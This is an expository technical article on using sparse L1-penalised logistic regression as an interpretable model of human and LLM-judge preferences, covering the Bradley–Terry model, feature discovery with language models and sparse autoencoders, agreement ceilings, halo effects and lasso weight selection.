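# Sparse logistic regression as a white-box model of preferences

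## Preference data, reward models and white-box models

Sparse logistic regression is a statistical method that predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features, most of which get a weight of exactly zero. Researchers who study large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, use it to find out why one response to a prompt is preferred to another. They describe the responses by features with plain names, such as "gives a direct answer" or "uses emojis", and fit weights that predict the preferred response. The L1 penalty, which grows with the size of the weights, pushes most of them to zero and leaves a list of features short enough to read. The fitted model is called a white-box preference model because anyone can inspect its features and weights directly. An opaque, or black-box, model may predict the same choices from billions of weights that have no names.

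Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from two studies. *Multi-Domain Explainability of Preferences* (Calderon, Ein-Dor and Reichart, 2025) fits a regression with an L1 penalty to the choices of people and of AI systems in eight domains, including food, travel and legal advice. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) analyses seven public datasets of human feedback. Its regression has no L1 penalty, but its features are sparse, with only about four non-zero for any one pair of responses.

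### Preference pairs and preference mechanisms

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response an annotator chose. Movva and colleagues illustrate it with the prompt "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" One response answers yes, because meat in a split roll is a sandwich. The other opens with emojis and replies that it depends on individual beliefs. The label doesn't record why the annotator chose a response. Someone who picked the "yes" may have liked its directness or its argument, or may simply dislike emojis.

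The preference mechanism is whatever makes the choice, and there are three main kinds. Human annotators are the oldest kind. Some are paid raters, while others label data without intending to, such as the Reddit users whose upvotes serve as preference labels in five of the eight domains in Calderon and colleagues. To be labeled as preferred, a Reddit comment must have at least 15 upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it is compared with. The two must also be similar in length, and the preferred comment must have been posted later, so that extra time to collect upvotes cannot explain its lead.

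An LLM judge is a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. Judges are cheap and have become the standard tool for automatic evaluation, but those that Calderon and colleagues tested changed their choice in 10% to 30% of cases when the two responses swapped places in the prompt. The third kind is the reward model, a neural network trained on preference pairs to score each response. The response with the higher score is taken as the preferred one.

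In practice, human and AI preference labels are mixed. Calderon and colleagues report eight domains under human preference, but one of them, UltraFeedback, is a dataset labeled by GPT-4.

### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which sports analysts use to rank teams. It gives each response a number r, its reward, and sets

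P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%; a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it, and a score of 3.2 means nothing by itself.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions under which annotators' choices follow this formula. Each response has a fixed utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with a personal bias and picks the response that looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's older model, which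 has a slightly different curve. The choice of σ is therefore partly a matter of convenience. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the model as a local approximation to a messier process and does not claim that human values really are a single number.

Sports analysts can estimate one number per team because teams play often. Public arena sites that rank chatbots can do the same for each model. Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 per model. But a response to a prompt typically appears in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate its reward, and a response not yet written has appeared in none. The solution is to compute the reward from features that many responses share.

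The simplest such computation is a weighted sum, r(A) = w·f(A), where f(A) lists the feature values of response A and w lists the weights. Substituting it into the formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(w·f(A) − w·f(B)) = σ(w·(f(A) − f(B))).

This is logistic regression with the feature difference, f(A) − f(B), as its input. Sun and colleagues trace the reduction to a 1973 paper by Springall. Language researchers were using it well before the current chatbots. For example, *APRIL* (2018), a system that learns to summarise documents from a user's comparisons, also applies weights to feature differences.

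Suppose the hot dog responses are compared on two features, "gives a direct answer" and "uses emojis", each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent, with invented weights of 0.9 and 0.4. The "yes" response has the values (1, 0) and the other response has (0, 1), so the difference is (1, −1). The weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so the model gives the "yes" response a probability of σ(0.5), or about 62%, of being preferred. To find real weights, a researcher codes the label y as +1 if A won and −1 if B won, writes x for the feature difference, and chooses the weights w that minimise the sum of log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) over all pairs. Confident wrong predictions add far more to this sum than confident correct ones, which add almost nothing.

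Ordinary logistic regression also adds a constant, the intercept, to the weighted sum. The preference model omits it because it would add a preference for whichever response came first. Without an intercept, the model treats the two responses symmetrically. Swapping them turns the difference from x into −x, and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the 62% for one response becomes 38% for the other. Calderon and colleagues enforce this symmetry in the data by adding a mirrored copy (−x, −y) of every pair. Movva and colleagues keep an intercept and include the difference in word count as a control, but they also shuffle which response comes first, which should keep the intercept close to zero.

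A feature that depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, has the same value for both responses, so it cancels in the subtraction. The topic can affect the prediction only by changing the weight of another feature, for instance if directness counts for more in legal questions than in film recommendations.

### What a reward model does, and what its score hides

Reward models use the same formula, but they compute r with a language model whose last layer outputs one number, instead of a weighted sum of named features. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that training this model is still logistic regression on reward differences.

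Developers need these scores for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method of turning a raw language model into an assistant. They collect preference pairs, train a reward model on them, and then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. This last step produces far too many responses for people to label, so the reward model scores them instead. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning, because it supplies the signal from which the system learns, and calls it a proxy objective. Some newer methods train the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but they still depend on what the labels contain.

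Many factors affect that one number. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the annotator's psychology and culture, and even the interface used for the comparison. One response can beat its rival by a gap of 1 because it is correct, and another can win by the same gap because it has bullet points. Movva and colleagues start from this problem and argue that reward models predict well which response will win but give no insight into why.

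On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbots, Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, and that the clearest examples are often appropriate refusals of toxic requests. A reward model trained on those votes can learn to give refusals lower scores, and a developer who looks only at the scores cannot easily notice this.

### Describing people and imitating judges

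Researchers fit the same regression for two purposes. One is to describe the preferences of a group of people or those recorded in a dataset. Movva and colleagues do this to tell developers what a model would learn from a dataset. A correlation is informative for that purpose, because a model can learn a pattern in the labels whether or not the pattern caused anyone's choice. If the regression fails to predict some labels, that may be partly because annotators were careless or disagreed.

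The other purpose is to imitate one particular LLM judge or reward model in order to explain it. The labels are the judge's own choices, and a faithful copy must reproduce its faults, including any unjustified preference for long answers. Calderon and colleagues explain eleven such mechanisms (nine configurations of LLM judges and two reward models), with human preference as a twelfth. The features are the same for all twelve and only the labels change, so each further mechanism takes little extra work once the features exist.

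A regression trained to imitate an opaque model is a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the opaque one. Calderon and colleagues, following earlier work by Lipton and by Doshi-Velez and Kim, reserve "interpretability" for how well people can understand a model and "explainability" for explanations of a model's predictions after the fact, though many authors use the words interchangeably. A white-box regression is readable by construction. If a developer used it as the reward model, its weights would fully describe how it turns features into a score. When the same regression imitates GPT-4o, its weights still describe the regression exactly, but they are only a hypothesis about GPT-4o.

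A close match between the two sets of choices is necessary for that hypothesis but does not prove it. Suppose a judge cares about factual accuracy, and accurate responses in the data also tend to sound expert. A regression with a large weight on "sounds expert" could match the judge on nearly every pair, but it would fail when a false response sounded expert. Calderon and colleagues say that their method is not causal, and they test their explanations by other means as well as by prediction.

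### Measuring a match, and why 100% is out of reach

Accuracy is the share of pairs for which a model picks the recorded winner. Random guessing gives 50%. Agreement is the share of pairs for which the white-box model picks the same winner as the judge or reward model.

Ties can make the agreement rate between two models depend on which one is used as the answer key. In the comparison by Calderon and colleagues, a reward model named QRM matches GPT-4o on 73.0% of pairs, but GPT-4o matches QRM on 57.6%. This is probably because they drop a pair only when the answer key has a tie, meaning that its choice changes with the order of the responses. Pairs on which GPT-4o ties are therefore excluded when GPT-4o is the key but count against it when QRM is. QRM and the other reward model, Skywork, have no such ties, and they match each other on 90.5% of pairs whichever is the key.

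AUC, the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms, measures how well a model ranks pairs. If one pair is drawn at random from those that response A won and another from those that response B won, the AUC is the chance that the model gave A a higher probability of winning in the first pair than in the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on the probability cutoff for predicting that A wins. The average AUC of 0.672 that Movva and colleagues report for their readable features therefore does not mean that the model was right on 67% of pairs.

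Annotators disagree with each other, and no model can match contradictory labels, so a perfect AUC of 1 is not a fair standard for the 0.672. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even someone who knew the true rewards would predict the label correctly only 73% of the time on pairs with a reward gap of 1. The same noise limits AUC, because some pairs with a high predicted probability for A will be labeled B. Movva and colleagues estimate the best achievable AUC by fine-tuning an opaque reward model on the same data, which reaches 0.766.

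Other researchers estimate the ceiling from how often annotators agree. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which panels of five raters compare graphic designs, the average rater sides with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time. The paper advises readers to be suspicious of any model score above 78%, since the most likely explanation is that test data leaked into training. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two experts agreed on 71.4% of the pairs, which the paper treats as a practical upper bound. It presents its own model's score of 65.68% as most of the way to that bound.

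That bound may be too low. When two experts disagree, one of them may have erred, and a model that always picks the response most experts would favour errs less often than either. How much less depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. If experts always agree on some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the best possible match with a single expert's label is 71.4%, the same as the bound. If all pairs are equally hard, the best possible match is about 83%, or about 92% against the majority of three experts. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, corrects for such errors. Its annotators agreed on 71.7% of comparisons with three possible labels, from which it estimates that each was right about 83.9% of the time. After this correction, a model with 60.3% raw agreement has an estimated 68.9% agreement with the correct labels.

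How closely a regression can match a machine's preferences depends partly on how consistent the machine is. An LLM judge that changes its preference with the order of the responses is noisy in much the same way as a person, which is why Calderon and colleagues drop its ties before they fit the regression. A reward model ordinarily gives the same text the same score every time, so its labels don't contain this noise. Yet their regression matches GPT-4o on 80.0% of pairs and QRM on only 69.6%. Inconsistent labels can't explain the roughly 30% of pairs on which the regression and QRM disagree. Either a weighted sum is too simple to represent what QRM computes, or the list of features omits something that affects QRM's scores.

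## Turning a pair of responses into readable features

A regression can give weight only to the features in its list. If annotators dislike emojis and the list has no feature for emojis, their choices will show up as weight on some other feature that differs between the responses, such as tone. Researchers have built these lists by hand, by asking a language model for suggestions, and by training a small neural network to find recurring differences between responses. The lists have ranged from 14 to 624 features.

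### Features written by researchers

In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) wrote 13 features by hand. They include virtues such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and faults such as bias, repetition and ignoring the context. The length of the response is a fourteenth feature. For each of the 13, a language model is given the user's request and one response, along with a prompt specific to that feature, and returns a number. Go and colleagues tried both GPT-3.5 and the much smaller Flan-T5-XL for this.

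They then standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation in the training data. If readability ratings average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, ratings of 8 and 5 become 1 and −0.5, and the feature difference is 1.5. Without this step, a feature with widely spread ratings would get a smaller weight than an equally important feature with narrowly spread ones. They get the weights by fitting a logistic regression of the kind described above to the differences.

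To keep only the most important features, Go and colleagues add a penalty to the regression and tune it by five-fold cross-validation. This repeatedly fits the model on four-fifths of the training data and tests it on the remaining fifth. In describing the experiments, they refer to the penalty only as "a regularization term". An L1 penalty would remove features from the list. The common alternative, a ridge or L2 penalty, grows with the squares of the weights and shrinks them without removing any.

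Other researchers have analyzed preferences by fitting regressions to hand-written lists of features. Calderon et al. cite studies by Sharma et al., Hosking et al. and Li et al. The Li study used 29 concepts and found that people respond to politeness and to whether a response shares their stance, while LLM judges give the most weight to factuality and safety.

A hand-written list of features is easy to understand, but a regression on it can only test what someone thought to include. None of the 13 features in Go and colleagues records whether a response refuses the request, so a regression on them could not have identified the dislike of refusals on LMArena. That dislike would probably have appeared as a preference for helpfulness. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) replaces Go and colleagues' features with automatically discovered ones and reports similar performance with the same number of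 features and better performance with more.

### Concepts proposed by a language model

Calderon and colleagues use Gemini-1.5-Pro, a Google language model, to write the list. They set aside 400 preference pairs in each of their eight domains for this and use another 400 to train and test the regression.

Gemini first reads a tenth of the queries in a domain and lists the subdomains and tasks it finds. In the food domain, these include baking, nutrition and recipe suggestions. The researchers keep up to ten of each, and Gemini tags every query with the ones that apply. They then build 300 batches of five pairs, whose queries may share a subdomain, a task, both or neither. Seeing five related pairs together encourages the model to name a pattern they share and ignore the quirks of a single response.

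For each batch, Gemini proposes ten concepts that could explain the preferences, with a one-sentence description of each. In some batches it sees both responses and explains why one won, and in others it sees only the winners or only the losers. In early trials Gemini kept returning the same general ideas, so in half of the batches the prompt forbids ten of them, including "Helpfulness", "Clarity" and "Accuracy".

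This yields up to 3,000 proposals per domain, many of them duplicates. A program reduces the words in each concept's name to their stems, so that "relevance" and "relevancy" both become "relev", and flags any two concepts that share a stem. Gemini decides whether the flagged concepts mean the same thing, and if they do, only the more widely found one remains. This leaves 624 concepts, of which 75 are shared, meaning they turned up in at least four of the eight domains. The rest belong to particular domains, from 58 in legal advice to 151 in UltraFeedback. Gemini then writes a definition of each concept, explaining what high and low scores indicate.

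The merging step misses synonyms with different stems, so it keeps "Helpfulness" separate from "Usefulness" and "Accuracy" separate from "Factuality". All four are among the ten shared concepts with the largest weights in the explanation of GPT-4o. For each pair, the regression may be splitting a single preference between two columns with nearly the same numbers.

The list may also depend less on the preference labels than the procedure suggests. When Calderon and colleagues repeated the discovery step with choices made by another model, Gemini-1.5-Flash, instead of humans, most of the concepts were the same. They suggest that the two sets of labels often coincide, and that Gemini may largely ignore the labels and use only the differences between the responses. If so, the 624 concepts are qualities that a language model associates with good or bad responses. This problem is limited because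 the regression later learns from the labels which concepts matter, but it cannot give a weight to a motive that Gemini would never list.

### Two ways to put a number on a concept

Each concept needs a numerical value for each pair. Gemini first marks which concepts are relevant to the pair, and the others get a 0. Calderon and colleagues then try two codings.

In the comparative coding, Gemini compares how well the two responses fit the concept's definition. The value is 1 if the first fits better, −1 if the second does and 0 for a draw. Gemini then repeats the comparison with the responses swapped, and the value becomes 0 if the two answers conflict. A 0 can therefore mean that the responses fit equally well, that the concept is irrelevant or that Gemini gave conflicting answers.

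In the score coding, Gemini rates each response separately from 1 to 7 on the concept, and the value is the difference between the two ratings. If the "yes" response to the hot dog question got 6 for directness and the other response got 2, the comparative coding would record 1 and the score coding would record 4. If the other response got 5 instead, both codings would record 1. A weight also means something different in each coding, since one unit is a win in the comparative coding and one point on the rating scale in the score coding.

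Neither coding is clearly better. Averaged over the twelve preference mechanisms, the regression predicts the mechanism's choice on 78.4% of pairs with the comparative coding and 77.0% with the score coding. For human preferences, the score coding is slightly ahead, at 66.0% against 65.5%. The comparative coding does slightly better even for the two reward models, which score each response alone instead of reading the two side by side as LLM judges do. Calderon and colleagues use the score coding for their charts of concept weights because it gives finer gradations.

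### Features from a judge's reasons

Both codings ask the language model about concepts from a fixed list. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses an open question instead. An LLM judge reads two items and explains in its own words how they differ and which is stronger in each respect. A second LLM call groups these explanations, or rationales, into a common set of features. For each pair, a feature is 1 if the judge named the first item as stronger, −1 if it named the second and 0 if it didn't mention the feature.

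A judge that mentions only what strikes it leaves most of this table at 0. The researchers fill the gaps with a statistical model in which every item has a hidden score on every feature. Write Δ for the difference between two items' scores on feature k. Then

P(the judge mentions feature k) = σ(log(2 cosh Δ) + γₖ),

P(the judge names the first item, if it mentions k) = σ(Δ + β).

The term log(2 cosh Δ) is a smooth approximation of the absolute value of Δ, so the judge is more likely to mention a feature when the items differ more on it. The number γₖ is the judge's general tendency to mention feature k, and β is its bias towards the item that comes first. With γₖ = −2, for example, the judge mentions the feature in about 21% of pairs where Δ = 0 and about 50% of pairs where Δ is 2 in either direction. In this model, the judge not mentioning a feature is evidence that the items are similar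 on it, whereas Calderon and colleagues put the zeros in their table into the regression as they are.

The researchers choose the hidden scores that best fit the table, with a ridge penalty that keeps them small and centred on zero. They then drop features whose scores they cannot estimate precisely from the data, or whose scores vary mostly because of estimation error. To test the method, they generated 200 cover letters with 16 known features, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16 for $3.45. GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once, found 13 for $0.26. Spending more on scoring did not improve this direct approach, because GPT-5.4 had never proposed the other three features.

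Arnaudo and colleagues tested this method on replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. This is their closest test to chatbot responses, on which they have not used the method. The method found 29 features, of which 16 passed the reliability filter. An L1-penalised logistic regression on those 16 picked the more persuasive of two replies 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for 3,205 hand-engineered features. Sixteen features that GPT-5.4 proposed from a description of the task, without seeing any data, reached 61.3%. With 800 test pairs, the margin of error is about three points either way, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The 16 features found from the data were more varied than GPT-5.4's. They carried about as much distinct information as six to eight unrelated features, compared with about four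 for GPT-5.4's.

### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Movva and colleagues first represent the responses as numbers and describe the features in words later. They use an OpenAI embedding model, a neural network that turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. They then subtract B's list from A's to get the embedding difference, e(A) − e(B). It contains a great deal of information about how the responses differ, but a person can't interpret any single entry.

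A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the difference in a more readable form. Its first half, the encoder, computes 32 activations, z₁ to z₃₂, as weighted sums of the 1,536 numbers and sets most of them to zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original difference from what is left:

e(A) − e(B) ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₃₂d₃₂.

Each d is a fixed list of 1,536 numbers that the network learns in training. The network has only about four non-zero activations to rebuild each difference, so it does best if each d captures a way in which responses often differ. The training objective also includes a term for rebuilding the difference from the first eight features alone, which encourages a mixture of broad and narrow features.

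The limit of four active features per pair is an average. In a training batch of 100 pairs, the network keeps the 400 strongest of the 3,200 activations, so a pair whose responses differ in many ways can have more than four active features, and a pair of near-copies can have fewer. Even with this activation sparsity, the regression can give all 32 features a non-zero weight.

Standard SAEs allow only positive activations, which works badly for comparisons. A zero on an emoji feature could mean that neither response uses emojis or that B uses more of them. In practice, the network learned two features for the same concept, one for each response. Movva and colleagues allow negative values. A positive activation means that A has more of the feature, a negative one means that B does, and zero means there is no notable difference.

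SAEs are better known for interpreting the inside of language models, where they may need tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues found that 32 were enough for response pairs, and that using more made the features more repetitive without predicting preferences better. The number of features still affects how much detail a reader sees. On Community Alignment, one of their seven datasets, an SAE with 32 features produced 24 distinct ones, and an SAE with 128 produced 72. Each dataset has its own SAE and therefore its own list of features.

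The SAE doesn't use the preference labels, so a developer can inspect its features before paying anyone to label the data. The features describe what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between responses on which a dataset could reveal a preference. If both responses in every pair express secular values, the labels can't show whether annotators prefer secular or traditional ones. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instructions, but the PRISM features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with the question, while those from Community Alignment concern topics and values. Movva and colleagues attribute this difference to how the responses were produced. PRISM sampled from 21 language models, while Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers with diverse values.

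The embeddings cover only the responses, so the SAE's features reflect the prompt only where the responses repeat or imply something about it. Text embeddings are also unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so Movva and colleagues first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems.

### Naming the SAE features

A feature needs a description before its activations can be interpreted. Movva and colleagues show GPT-5 five response pairs from the top 5% of a feature's activations and ask what distinguishes the two responses. A typical answer is "provides direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions". They repeat the question with different pairs to get five candidate descriptions.

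To test a description, a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, labels each of 300 other pairs on which the feature is active as 1 if the description applies more to A, −1 if it applies more to B and 0 if it applies to neither. Description fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's activations. The researchers keep the candidate description with the highest fidelity and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant after correcting for testing many features.

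On average, 19.6 of the 32 SAE features pass. When Movva and colleagues replaced the SAE with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions in which data vary most, only 4.9 of 32 passed. When they used the 32 individual embedding entries with the highest variance, 12.7 passed. The SAE is therefore better than either alternative at finding differences that a language model can put into words.

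Movva and colleagues call the features that pass "high-fidelity", a generous term given that a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass with 300 pairs and a correction for 32 tests. The mean fidelity of the SAE features is 0.33, so a typical description accounts for roughly 11% of the variation in its feature. Even a perfect description would score below 1, because the labels have three values and the activations vary continuously, while choosing the best of five candidates raises the figure slightly. The descriptions still leave out most of what makes a feature active. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they are incomplete and advise users to read examples across the range of a feature's values before relying on its name.

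They also compared their features with those of *Inverse Constitutional AI*, a method by Findeis and co-authors that asks a language model to propose principles from individual preference pairs and then clusters them. They took ten features per method from each of five datasets, or 50 per method. When fitted with the others from the same method, 43 of the SAE features predicted preferences significantly, compared with 28 of the LLM-proposed ones. The SAE features were more specific than the proposed principles, which included broad ones such as answering the question directly. On PKU, a safety dataset, each method had eight significant features. When both sets were included in a single regression on that dataset, all eight proposed principles remained significant, but only four SAE features did.

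### Whether people agree on what a concept means

Calderon and colleagues asked six students to do the same comparative task as Gemini. Each student judged ten concepts on each of 40 pairs, making 400 judgements. For each concept, they could answer that the first response fitted it better, the second fitted it better, the two were equal, or the concept was irrelevant.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for lucky matches:

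κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average κ between two students was 0.27. If two students would agree on 40% of items by chance, for instance, this corresponds to agreement on about 56%. The κ between Gemini and the students' majority vote was 0.33.

The second figure doesn't show that Gemini is a better annotator than the students, because a majority vote is steadier than one person's answers. Another student might also have matched the majority vote better than the students matched each other. The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and Reichart developed with Rotem Dror, therefore compares the LLM with individual annotators. Gemini's labels were at least as close to the majority vote as an individual student's 85% of the time. Ties count in Gemini's favour, so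 the 85% is not an accuracy. Gemini also passed the test at a setting Calderon and colleagues call conservative.

This supports using Gemini in place of a student, but it does not make the concepts clear. Two people who read the same definition of a concept such as "Authority" will often disagree about which response has more of it. A large weight on "Authority" therefore means that the preference mechanism favours what Gemini labels as authority, which may differ from what the reader has in mind.

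The study also pools its results over all concepts, so good results on clear concepts can mask poor results on vague ones. With 400 judgements per student, it covered at most 400 of the 624 concepts, and possibly far fewer. Movva and colleagues do test every feature separately, but GPT-5-mini supplies the labels for that test.

### When a rating carries the overall verdict

Suppose Gemini decides early on that response A is better and then favours A on every concept. The ratings would still look like separate judgements of clarity, expertise and tone, but each would partly repeat the same verdict. Write mⱼ for what the pair deserves on concept j, v for Gemini's overall verdict (1 or −1) and h for the strength of the leak. If each rating equals mⱼ + hv, the weighted sum becomes

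Σ wⱼ(mⱼ + hv) = Σ wⱼmⱼ + h(Σ wⱼ)v.

The verdict enters the prediction through the second term, although no feature is labeled as the verdict. Ratings that each leak a little information about the verdict can together leak a lot. If 19 ratings each independently matched the verdict 70% of the time, a simple majority would match it about 97% of the time.

If Gemini's preference between the two responses influenced its feature ratings, the regression would look more accurate, but its explanation would be less informative. The regression could use Gemini's preference for A to predict that people prefer A, while its weights made clarity and expertise look like the reasons. If the regression were explaining Gemini's own choices, the explanation would be circular.

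Psychologists call the spread of a general impression into separate ratings a halo effect, and LLMs show it too. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLMs grade 2,377 essays and found that sub-scores from a single call reflected a common impression. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved the effect. The study found no credible evidence that the halo was worse in LLMs than in trained human graders, so hiring people would not necessarily remove it. To reduce the halo effect, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its LLM judges assess one criterion at a time in its main runs.

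Calderon and colleagues put up to 20 concepts in each call, which saves money but makes a halo effect more likely. They also ask for a short explanation before each answer, which may keep the judgements more separate. Go and colleagues use a separate prompt for each feature, but one of their features is helpfulness, which is also what annotators labeled their datasets for, so that prompt comes close to asking the language model for the verdict itself. Go and colleagues also used a different language model, Claude, to evaluate the final responses, in case GPT-3.5's preferences had influenced the features. The model in Arnaudo and colleagues corrects for the order of the items but not for a halo effect, since it assumes that the judge's statements about different features are independent once the items' scores are known.

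Calderon and colleagues don't test for leakage directly, but some of their results are relevant. Of the eleven LLM judges and reward models, the regression agrees most often with the two versions of Gemini-1.5-Pro, the model that supplied the ratings. It agrees with them on 84.1% and 85.0% of pairs, compared with 80.0% for GPT-4o. Leakage would produce this pattern, but so would a model applying "Clarity" the same way when it rates and when it judges.

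Some evidence also suggests that the ratings contain more than the verdict. Gemini-1.5-Pro matches GPT-4o on only 74.3% of pairs, fewer than the regression does, which would be unlikely if the ratings contained only Gemini's verdict. However, Gemini's ties appear to count against it, so the true gap is smaller and may not exist. Arnaudo and colleagues' results on debate replies are clearer. An LLM judge asked directly which reply was more persuasive was right 56.9% of the time, while a regression on LLM ratings of the 29 features was right 62.6% of the time. A regression given only the judge's verdict would not have gained nearly six points.

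A direct test would be simple but expensive. Researchers could rate the same pairs with one concept per call and see how much the weights change. They could also add the rating model's overall verdict to the regression as a separate feature. If the weights on the named concepts then fell sharply, that would mean the ratings on those concepts had been reflecting the overall verdict.

SAE features largely avoid the problem because the embedding model isn't asked to judge the responses. A language model names the features but doesn't set their values. However, the embedding model is also opaque, and the average fidelity of 0.33 shows that the names fit the features only loosely. In Calderon and colleagues' method, each concept has a clear definition, but an opaque process decides how well a response meets it.

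Both models are therefore white-box only once the features have been computed. Anyone can check how a value of 1 on "Clarity" changes the prediction, but not how Gemini chose that value. They can still read the two responses and dispute the rating, which they couldn't do with an unnamed number inside a reward model.

The opaque model that grades the responses can also change while the regression weights stay the same. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of model versions and found that the newer version was harsher or more lenient in every pair, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. The score coding subtracts one response's rating from the other's, which would cancel a uniform shift but not one that affected some kinds of response more than others. With an uneven shift, the same weight on "Clarity" would apply to a different quantity.

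## How the L1 penalty selects and shrinks weights

An ordinary logistic regression on the 624 concepts of Calderon and colleagues would give almost all of them a non-zero weight. Even a concept that influences nobody's choice will, by chance, appear slightly more often in the winning responses or in the losing ones, and the regression fits a small weight to that imbalance. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of each weight, so a weight becomes non-zero only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. The penalty also pulls the remaining weights towards zero, so it affects both which concepts the model keeps and how important they look. Statisticians call a linear or logistic regression with this penalty the lasso.

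None of this applies to the regression of Movva and colleagues, where no penalty selects or shrinks the weights on the 32 SAE features.

### The objective and the condition for a zero

The penalised regression chooses the weights w that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|.

The first term is the logistic loss, averaged over the n preference pairs. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by the penalty strength λ. The model is ordinary logistic regression when λ = 0, and every weight is zero when λ is large enough.

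Whether a particular weight is zero depends on the slope of the average loss, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. For feature j the slope is

gⱼ = −(1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢⱼ (1 − Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the recorded winner of pair i. Pairs that the model already predicts with confidence have a small 1 − Pᵢ and contribute little.

Suppose wⱼ is zero and a researcher raises it to a tiny positive number ε. The loss changes by gⱼε and the penalty rises by λε, so the total falls only if gⱼ is below −λ. Lowering the weight to −ε changes the loss by −gⱼε and again raises the penalty by λε, so the total falls only if gⱼ is above λ. Between these limits, neither move helps. The weight therefore stays at exactly zero as long as

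|gⱼ| ≤ λ.

When a weight is not zero, the two slopes must cancel, so gⱼ is −λ if the weight is positive and λ if it is negative. Any weights that meet these conditions minimize the objective, because it is convex and every local minimum is therefore a global one.

Calderon and colleagues add a mirrored copy of each pair to their data, replacing (x, y) with (−x, −y). This leaves the product y w·x unchanged, so a pair and its copy have the same loss and the same slope. The average loss is therefore the same with or without the copies, and so is the effect of a given λ. With the copies, every feature averages exactly zero and each label appears equally often, so even a program that always fits an intercept will set it to zero.

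The copies contain no new information, so a program that treats them as extra data will report standard errors that are too small by a factor of about 1.4. A pair and its copy must also both be in the training data or both in the test data, since a symmetric model trained on one has effectively been trained on the other. Calderon and colleagues keep them together in their main split by adding the copies only after separating the test pairs.

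### A common weak feature and a rare strong one

This example uses two invented features, each coded 1 if response A has more of the feature, −1 if response B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The responses differ on "gives a direct answer" in 45% of pairs, and the more direct response wins 60% of those. They differ on "cites a source" in only 10% of pairs, but the response with the source wins 90% of those. To keep the arithmetic simple, no pair differs on both.

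Call the share of pairs in which a feature differs its prevalence, p, and the share of those pairs won by the response with more of it its win rate, q. When all weights are zero, the model gives every response a 50% chance, so 1 − Pᵢ is ½ for every pair. The product yᵢxᵢⱼ is 1 in a share pq of the pairs, −1 in a share p(1 − q) and 0 in the rest. Its average is p(2q − 1), and half of that gives the slope:

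|gⱼ| = p·|q − ½|.

A feature gets a non-zero weight as soon as λ drops below its threshold, which is 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045 for directness and 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040 for citing a source. As λ falls, directness, which is common but weak, therefore enters the model just before citing a source, which is rare but strong.

Each threshold is also the gain in accuracy that its feature would bring on its own. A model that picked the more direct response and guessed on all other pairs would be right 54.5% of the time, 4.5 points better than chance. One that used only sources would be right 54% of the time. With this coding, the first feature to get a nonzero weight as the L1 penalty weakens is the one that would improve accuracy most on its own, even if its effect in any single pair is weak.

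Once a feature is in, its weight β gives the response with more of it a winning probability of σ(β). The slope is then −p(q − σ(β)). For q above ½, setting this equal to −λ gives

σ(β) = q − λ/p.

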